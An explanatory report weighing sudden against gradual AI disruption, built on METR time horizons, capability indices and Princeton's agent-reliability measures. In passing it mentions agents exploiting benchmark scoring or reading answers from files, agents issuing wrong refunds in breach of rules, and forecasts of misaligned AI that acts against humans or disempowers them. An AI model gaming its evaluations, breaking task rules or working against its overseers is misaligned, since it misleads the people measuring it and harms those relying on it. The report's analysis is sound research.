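# Sudden or gradual disruption from AI: weighing rising capability against unreliability

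## What is claimed, and how to state it so that it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly in the 2020s, and people who follow it closely disagree about how fast it will change the economy and daily life. Some expect abrupt change within a few years. Others expect change that may eventually be as large but will take decades, because AI systems still make mistakes that limit what people will entrust to them, and because organisations are slow to rearrange their work.

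A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or other output. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to complete a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and researchers usually measure it as average success on a benchmark. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the system does what it can do.

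In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) uses an example to distinguish capability from reliability. Suppose an agent scores 70% on a set of tasks. It may complete the same 70% every time, in which case a company can give it those tasks and keep the others for people. But an agent with the same score may instead fail on any task, without warning, three times in ten, which makes it close to useless for unsupervised work.

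The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that, as of December 2026, AI systems complete long software tasks, have found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, and have produced a computer-checked proof for one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. He also recounts that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, has proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems are much weaker where nobody can easily check the result, as in work that calls for creativity or judgement. They also fail unpredictably enough that, in Narayanan's view, a company can have only two of the following in an agent: general-purpose use, full automation and high stakes.

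### The case for sudden change

The argument runs in four steps.

1. Capability rises on many kinds of task at once. Even prominent sceptics accept this. In a joint statement of November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, people from both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system, with no tuning for each test, would outscore the best humans on all the main benchmarks of the time.
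2. Usefulness depends on thresholds, meaning levels of capability or reliability at which a use that did not pay begins to pay. Tom Davidson, who studied the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives one reason in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. The tasks in a job hang together in a messy way, and workplaces assume one person who has the full context. An AI that can do a fifth of the tasks therefore helps little until someone reorganises the work, which typically takes decades. If AI goes from a fifth of the tasks to all of them in a few years, there is no time to reorganise, and an AI that can do the whole job may follow closely on the first one worth having.
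3. Crossing a threshold opens many uses together, because the same model can serve a lawyer, a doctor and a programmer. Or it speeds up AI's own progress: AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. This loop is known as recursive self-improvement.
4. Nobody can list the new uses beforehand. The signatories of the joint statement compare the task to asking someone in 1990 how the internet would transform society.

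The unpredictability in the last step does little to settle the dispute, since people who expect gradual disruption also accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that chatbot conversations feed. The wave of AI election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. Unpredictability is also a risk for anyone arguing for sudden change, because a forecast of large effects that nobody can name is very hard to prove wrong. The argument depends mostly on the thresholds and on what follows from crossing them.

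### The case for gradual change

The fullest statement of the other view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. "Normal" is a slightly misleading word, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. They argue that to affect the economy, new AI methods have to become products, people have to adopt them, and their use has to spread through firms and institutions, a process economists call diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that methods may improve suddenly, but deny that this leads directly to a sudden economic effect.

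One reason to expect gradual disruption is that a system can be capable without being reliable. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours, by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades, because they had to practise on real roads and each round could grow only as far as safety allowed. Another reason is bottlenecks, the steps that limit a whole process however fast the others become. Narayanan's example is medicine, where a clinical trial may need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. A third reason is that organisations change slowly. Factories took about four decades to benefit much from electric power.

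Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that once a machine can do a task cheaply, the value of that task falls and people move to work that machines do not yet do. The set of "economically valuable tasks" therefore keeps shifting, and there may never be a date when AI takes over most of them.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. The reply objects that Narayanan and Kapoor drew their evidence from cautious users such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. In the project's scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. The reply also points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The two decades spent on self-driving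 cars may therefore reflect how much data the AI of the period needed, which could change. This is a good answer on driving, but it works less well on clinical trials, because a system that learns quickly from few patients still has to wait to see what happens to them.

### Where the dispute comes from

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, argues that a machine that surpassed humans in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could design a better one. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online how quickly this process would run. As the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2013) summarises it, Yudkowsky's scenario had an AI improving itself until it could take over the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected something closer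 to the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades or centuries, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a "slow takeoff", where takeoff is the passage from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. He expected this to take a matter of years, and expected weaker systems to have transformed the economy before the strongest ones arrived.

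### Three meanings of "sudden"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for different events. From here on, a "sudden change" means a large change in a stated measure within a stated short period, faster than the earlier trend implies. Such a change can happen without a break in the curve. The AI Futures Project writes that "there are no discontinuities in our model" and compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it. Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under a year with progress continuous throughout.

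A sudden change may be in capability, usefulness or effect on society, and any one of these can jump without the other two. The Riemann proof is a leap in capability, perhaps the most important advance in mathematics in a century by Williams's estimate, but by itself it does nothing for a freight company or a hospital ward. Usefulness can jump after a small gain in reliability. If a firm can use an agent only when 99 results in 100 are right, a rise from 90 to 98 doesn't help it, but the next point is worth a great deal. Even then, the agent may have no visible effect on society, for instance if it designs drugs that then spend a decade in trials.

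AI's effects on society can also increase suddenly without any new capability or use. Davidson describes a case in which AI companies keep their best systems for their own research and later release them all at once. The systems would have been capable and useful for some time before the companies decided to release them.

Davidson's forecast gives different timescales for what AI could do and what it actually does. He guesses that it will take about three years to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He guesses that it will take about ten years for AI to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, provided that the systems do what their makers intend. If they do not, he expects the effects to come faster than the gains in capability, because AI systems acting against humans would not wait for anyone to deploy them.

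### What each side concedes

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, at least about the next few years. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team accepts that AI will behave like a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", systems that can do almost everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if such systems arrive and go into use within a decade. None of the signatories would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

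Narayanan restated his position in July 2026, saying that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. This exception is narrower than it sounds, because he separates recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can do a wide range of economically valuable work, and superintelligence, and holds that none of them implies any other. A company could achieve recursive self-improvement in its laboratory without anyone losing a job that week, because the obstacles to disruption lie outside the laboratory. He also notes that "recursive self-improvement" could describe anything from automated tinkering with a model's settings, which people have done for a long time, to replacing the creativity of all the world's AI researchers. Until someone specifies which of these counts, it will be hard to tell whether his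 exception has occurred.

Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he concedes more. He breaks the fast view into three claims: that AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Williams finds none of the sceptics' arguments decisive, and he thinks the strongest count only against the speed and the scale, so if he is right, the remaining disagreement is largely about numbers.

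### Statements that events could prove wrong

Few of the proposed tests contain numbers. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) lists four things that would have to be true for recursive self-improvement to be near, including that AI writes better code every few months and that engineers hand over more work with no loss of quality. Both could hold for years without anything sudden happening. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This test has a date, but people could argue indefinitely over what "fairly" and "worked" mean.

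Christiano's test is much better. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, it counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first year in which it doubles. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled without having first doubled over a period at most four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though the records for the latter are sparse.

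This test separates Christiano from Yudkowsky but not either of them from Narayanan. Output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year, compared with about 23 years at a more familiar 3%. Christiano's "slow" world would therefore feel sudden to almost everyone in it. If growth stays near 3%, neither doubling happens and the test has no result. An eight-year doubling, or about 9% growth a year, is a more useful line between the two forecasts.

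The table gives one statement for each meaning of "sudden". The capability measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. According to the figures Williams cites, the time horizon on certain software tasks has doubled every three to four months since 2024.

| What jumps | Measure | Sudden change means | Gradual change looks like |
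|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Time horizon on software tasks | A 64-fold rise within 12 months, by the end of 2030 | A rise of 8 to 16 times a year, the trend since 2024, or less |
| Usefulness | Share of the work in a named occupation that employers let AI finish with no person checking each result | From under 10% to over 50% within two years, by the end of 2030 | The same rise over a decade or more |
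| Effect on society | World output | A doubling within eight years, by the end of 2040 | A doubling in about 23 years, at 3% growth |

The cut-offs are judgement calls, and anyone who prefers different ones should choose them before looking at the data. The capability cut-off is deliberately high because the existing trend is already steep. A 64-fold increase in a year requires a doubling every two months. If capability passes its cut-off and output does not, Narayanan's account of the obstacles will look correct, even though the AI Futures Project was right about capability.

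Output is also a late signal, and it could miss the worst case entirely. Davidson estimates a roughly 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when a system first becomes able to disempower humanity. Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suggests tracking physical technology instead, once AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in one calendar year. On the fast view, the figure would soon reach centuries, while many sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster. Even a crude measurement could distinguish between these predictions, but people would first have to agree on what counts as a year of progress in a field such as batteries.

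## Measuring how fast general capability is rising

The time horizon, the measure of capability in the table above, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A rise from 60% to 70% on a benchmark shows that a model has improved, but not how much more work it can take on. METR measures capability in hours of skilled human work, which is easier to picture than a benchmark score but also more likely to be misread.

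### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR had no valid times and used an expert's value.
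3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.
4. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t). The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects the model's overall strength, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length.
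5. METR reads off the length at which p is 50%, where the log odds are zero and log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the horizon is shorter by ln(4)/β doublings.

The gap between the two horizons is large. The LessWrong post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for o3 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models from 2025. The table also includes METR's figures for an older and a newer model.

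| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 6 |
| o3 (2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | about 5 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), first estimate | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | about 14 |

For someone who needs four successes in five, the horizon is therefore at most a fifth of the headline 50% horizon. The GPT-5 figures imply that β is about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about 43%. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have followed very similar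 trends.

When a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, the 50% is its average success rate across two-hour tasks, and its odds on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The horizon also partly mixes capability with reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the peer-reviewed account of the method, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

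### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the 50% horizon of the best public models was about an hour, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the set of tasks, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, though the model was the same, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89.

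Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised tasks. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, less than the "full working week" in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

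Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings. Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, compared with METR's 3.6. The mismatch is not very surprising, because METR fits its trend to many models and the two endpoints are based on different tasks, but it gives some idea of how imprecise the figure is.

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so 27 hours becomes about 270, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. At the older rate of seven months, they grow 3.3-fold, to about 90 hours, or a little over two weeks. Horizons would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in autumn 2028 at the faster rate and in mid-2030 at the slower one. A 64-fold annual rise, the first section's cut-off for sudden change, would give about 1,700 hours by November 2027, far more than either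 rate would.

These are all 50% horizons. If 50% horizons remain 5 to 14 times as long as 80% horizons, a 50% horizon of 270 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 19 to 54 hours.

One argument for the slower rate concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. *metr time horizons now 10x year* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company can multiply this spending quickly while it is small, but can't keep doing so once it is a large part of the budget. The November doubling time is longer than the 89 days METR gave in January, but this is weak evidence that a slowdown has begun because the tasks changed in between.

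### Where the reading goes wrong

Estimates of the longest horizons are based on very little data. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, METR had measured human times for only five. When a model passes almost every task, there are also few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the two ends are about 13 months of progress apart. The new tasks allow longer horizons to be measured, but Faisal reports that their human times are mostly estimates too.

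However, errors in the level of the time horizons have little effect on the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be 12 or 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by a little over four months. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. Correcting them could change the doubling time.

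A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. METR models difficulty as a straight-line function of the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve instead, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was therefore less impressive than it looked. Outside that range the relation is close to a straight line, so the finding gives little reason to discount the growth since GPT-5.

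Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so exponential growth in hours is not the same as exponential growth in capability. This seems right, and it should make forecasters wary of claims that models have become "ten times more capable". The objection matters less when forecasting which jobs a firm could hand over to AI, because hours of work are close to what the forecaster wants to know.

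These time horizons are measured on a particular kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. It found similar exponential trends but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on which tasks are chosen and which people the models are compared with.

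METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with full instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new freelancer about two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when METR grades the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

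### Work that calls for judgement

In the November update, METR tries to address this last problem by including tasks whose results a program cannot score, chosen because they matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's staff graded them. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

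Performance on the design task is nevertheless improving. METR rated the best designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". This bar is presumably lower than the standard METR would apply in its own research, since otherwise the two findings would contradict each other. Sceptics can cite the remaining gap, while those who expect sudden change can cite the progress made in a year. Neither side can calculate a doubling time, because there are few such tasks and the grades have no units.

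METR's separate tests of Anthropic's models show a similar division. METR (2026) gave Opus 5.5 five tasks, including rating a set of conceptual arguments and competing in an AI research contest called the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. In a later evaluation, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results in that contest. Those results are weak evidence of whether its judgement improved as much.

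### How general are the gains?

A forecast based on general capability needs a broader measure than software tasks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks with the statistical methods examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives each model one ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best reproduce the actual results. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the drawback of this breadth is that the score has no everyday unit, so ten points can't be converted into hours of work.

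A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a steady rise in the ECI is some evidence that the gains are general. This evidence isn't conclusive, because companies can train for many benchmarks at once. The index covers many subjects but leaves out most work that is hard to score, since every benchmark has a scoring rule.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have gained on the ECI about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*,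 found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the published graph quite well. A forecast based on this fit would show slower future gains than one based on a doubled rate, because the jump happens only once.

OpenAI's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, have broken from their earlier trend, but the ECI and METR's capability index have not, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text as they work. If so, a large improvement in predicting text need not bring an equally large improvement in capability.

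A harder test of generality is whether high scores carry over to ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of the ECI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons that forecasters had inferred from ECI scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, which Faisal gives as about 16 and 9 minutes. These ratios are rough, because the inferred horizons are extrapolated from an index and the companies' tasks are not METR's. But they are much larger than the factor of 2.3 from errors in human timing, so using the 27-hour figure to forecast office work requires a separate estimate of how well models do that work.

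## Measuring reliability apart from capability

A time horizon and an index score are both averages over many attempts, so a company cannot tell from either whether an agent that completes a task today will complete it again tomorrow. The company needs to know this before it stops checking the agent's work.

### One success in five tries, or five in five

Researchers measure an agent's performance over repeated attempts at a task in two ways. Pass@k is its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries, and pass^k is its chance of succeeding in all k. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. For an agent with a 70% success rate, pass@5 is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%, and pass^5 is 0.7^5, or 17%. This agent would suit a job that needs one good result in five tries, but not one that needs five successes in a row.

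Narayanan's steadier agent, which completes the same 70% of tasks every time, scores 70% on both measures. An agent that averages 70% can therefore have a pass^5 between 17% and 70%, with a lower score indicating more random failures.

This helps in interpreting the recent benchmark results that Witkin (2026) collects in *AI's Reliability Gap*. On TaxBench, which uses questions from real tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro averages about 78% and has a pass^5 of about 29%. Since 0.78^5 is also 29%, its failures look almost entirely random, unless the second figure was calculated from the first. On a banking version of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, GPT-5.5 averages about 37% and has a pass^4 of about 21%. If its failures were random, its pass^4 would be about 2%. The banking agent's problem is therefore mostly low capability, though Witkin treats both results as signs of unreliability.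 More than half of its successes come from tasks it completes every time, and a bank that could identify those tasks could give them to the agent.

### Twelve measures from Princeton

Repeatability is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the fullest attempt to measure the rest, takes four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields and defines twelve measures for them. The table gives the range of scores (1 is perfect) across 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

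| Dimension | Measure | What it compares | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across identical runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Kinds of action | Which actions the agent takes in each run | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | The sequence in which it takes them | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
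| | Environment | Success when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Success when the instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes and in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Confidence and result, task by task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
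| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Each robustness measure is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal rate, capped at 1.

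Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every result and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. Discrimination is the chance that, given one success and one failure, the agent was more confident about the success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines the two and equals 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

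The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

They tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench they used 26 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness set to zero where the provider allowed it. They then simulated faults in 20% of tool calls, changed formats (for example, 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00) and reworded each task five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and a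 separate model checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

### What improved and what hardly did

Calibration improved noticeably. Early models often predicted success on tasks they then failed. Newer ones, especially Anthropic's, give estimates closer to their real success rates, though every agent remained overconfident on τ-bench. Newer models also break fewer rules. The most common violation is a wrong charge or refund. Witkin estimates from the study's charts that GPT-5.5 commits medium or severe violations on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. Those rates are too high for an airline to let such an agent handle customers' money unsupervised.

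Consistency between runs improved little. On GAIA, agents did not get better at telling their own successes from their failures, and some recent models were worse at it than earlier ones. The most accurate agent in the tracker completes 80% of tasks, but its discrimination score of 0.54 is barely better than chance. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than the models they replaced.

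Agents coped well with faults and changed formats, but on GAIA several did much worse when the team reworded the question. The fault test may have been mild, since a crashed server should disrupt an agent more than a rephrased request. In the study's pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the faults would remain after these retries, affecting roughly 2% of all calls.

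Rabanser and colleagues also found that larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. A simpler explanation for part of this is that weak models fail at the same tasks every time. The least accurate agent in the tracker completes 17% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost as high as the 0.81 to 0.87 of the four most accurate.

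The order of actions is a fairer test because, according to Princeton University's *Methodology*, this measure compares only successful runs. Two agents with accuracies of 28% and 44% score 0.75 and 0.76, while the most accurate agent scores 0.63. This supports the Princeton explanation, although weak agents succeed mainly on easy tasks, which probably leave less room for variety.

### Is this really separate from accuracy?

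The main finding is that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. That finding depends on reliability measures that do not simply follow accuracy. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, asked whether the twelve measures overlap. The tracker's figures partly answer this question, since accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents, which is very high for two supposedly distinct properties.

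Most of this comes from the Brier score, whose correlation with accuracy is about 0.93. An agent that always reports complete confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its "reliability" rises with accuracy even though it still reports complete confidence when it is wrong. The correlation with accuracy is only about 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of reliability apart from accuracy, but the case that reliability lags capability would, if anything, be stronger without the Brier score.

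How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on the scale. Between the least and the most accurate agent, accuracy rises from 17% to 80% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.85. Reliability looks nearly flat by comparison, partly because it starts much closer to its maximum. As a share of the least accurate agent's distance from a perfect score, the gain is 76% for accuracy and 52% for reliability.

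The final version of the study also corrects an error in the formula for outcome consistency. The original formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so four successes in five counted the same as three. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the early results, gives a range of 30% to 75%, which is in effect the share of tasks with five identical outcomes. The team also found that some agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their working directory or from copies online, and closed these routes. Neither change reversed the main finding.

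Two benchmarks are a small sample of the work people might give an agent, and the team ran each with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, had agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. GPT-5.4 completed 95% of the tasks with OpenAI's own scaffold and 51% with another. Opus 4.5 scored 82% with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of what looks like a model's unreliability may therefore come from its scaffold, which a company can fix without waiting for a better model.

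The same study repeated some of the Princeton measurements on five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with five runs per task. More accurate agents were also more consistent, as one would expect when accuracy is near its maximum and few failures remain to vary. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether they succeeded. None of the agents beat random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. This inability is the Princeton result that has held up best, though the evidence isn't independent, since Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan worked on both studies.

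Other researchers doubt that any single score is enough. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) measured how much coding agents vary in the number of steps they take, the commands they run and the changes they submit. Variation in steps correlated only weakly with variation in commands (0.14) and not at all with variation in the final changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions for agents that act on the outside world or keep memories: whether they can recover from failure and whether people can govern them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps the measures separate and has testers set a minimum for each before testing starts. That seems the sensible way to use them, because good calibration does not make up for issuing wrong refunds.

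### How much reliability a use needs

The answer depends mainly on whether anyone checks the work. Suppose a person would charge H for a task, running the agent costs R and checking its result costs C. If the checker catches every failure and a person then redoes the task, the average cost with the agent is R + C + (1 − p)H. This is less than H when

p > (R + C) / H.

Suppose a task takes a person an hour and costs $60. An agent costs $3 to run, checking its result takes 15 minutes, or $15, and a person redoes the task if the agent fails. Delegation saves money once the agent's success rate exceeds 18/60, or 30%. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time lowers the average cost to $36, even if its failures are random. If checking takes 45 minutes, the break-even rate rises to 80%, and the same agent raises the average cost to $66. For supervised work, making results quicker to check can be worth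 as much as a better model.

Without a checker, the success rate an agent needs depends on how much its errors cost. If each task saves an amount S and each failure costs N times S, using the agent is worthwhile when (1 − p)N is below 1, or when the success rate p is above 1 − 1/N. The agent must succeed more than 90% of the time if an error costs ten times what a task saves, and more than 99% of the time if it costs 100 times what a task saves. Rabanser and colleagues think high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999%, which by this formula corresponds to errors costing between 1,000 and 100,000 times what a task saves.

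In practice, checking falls between the two cases because people miss some failures. In the $60 example, suppose the checker misses one failure in ten and each missed failure costs $6,000. The break-even success rate then rises from 30% to about 94%. So human checking does not make a mediocre agent safe to use where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot.

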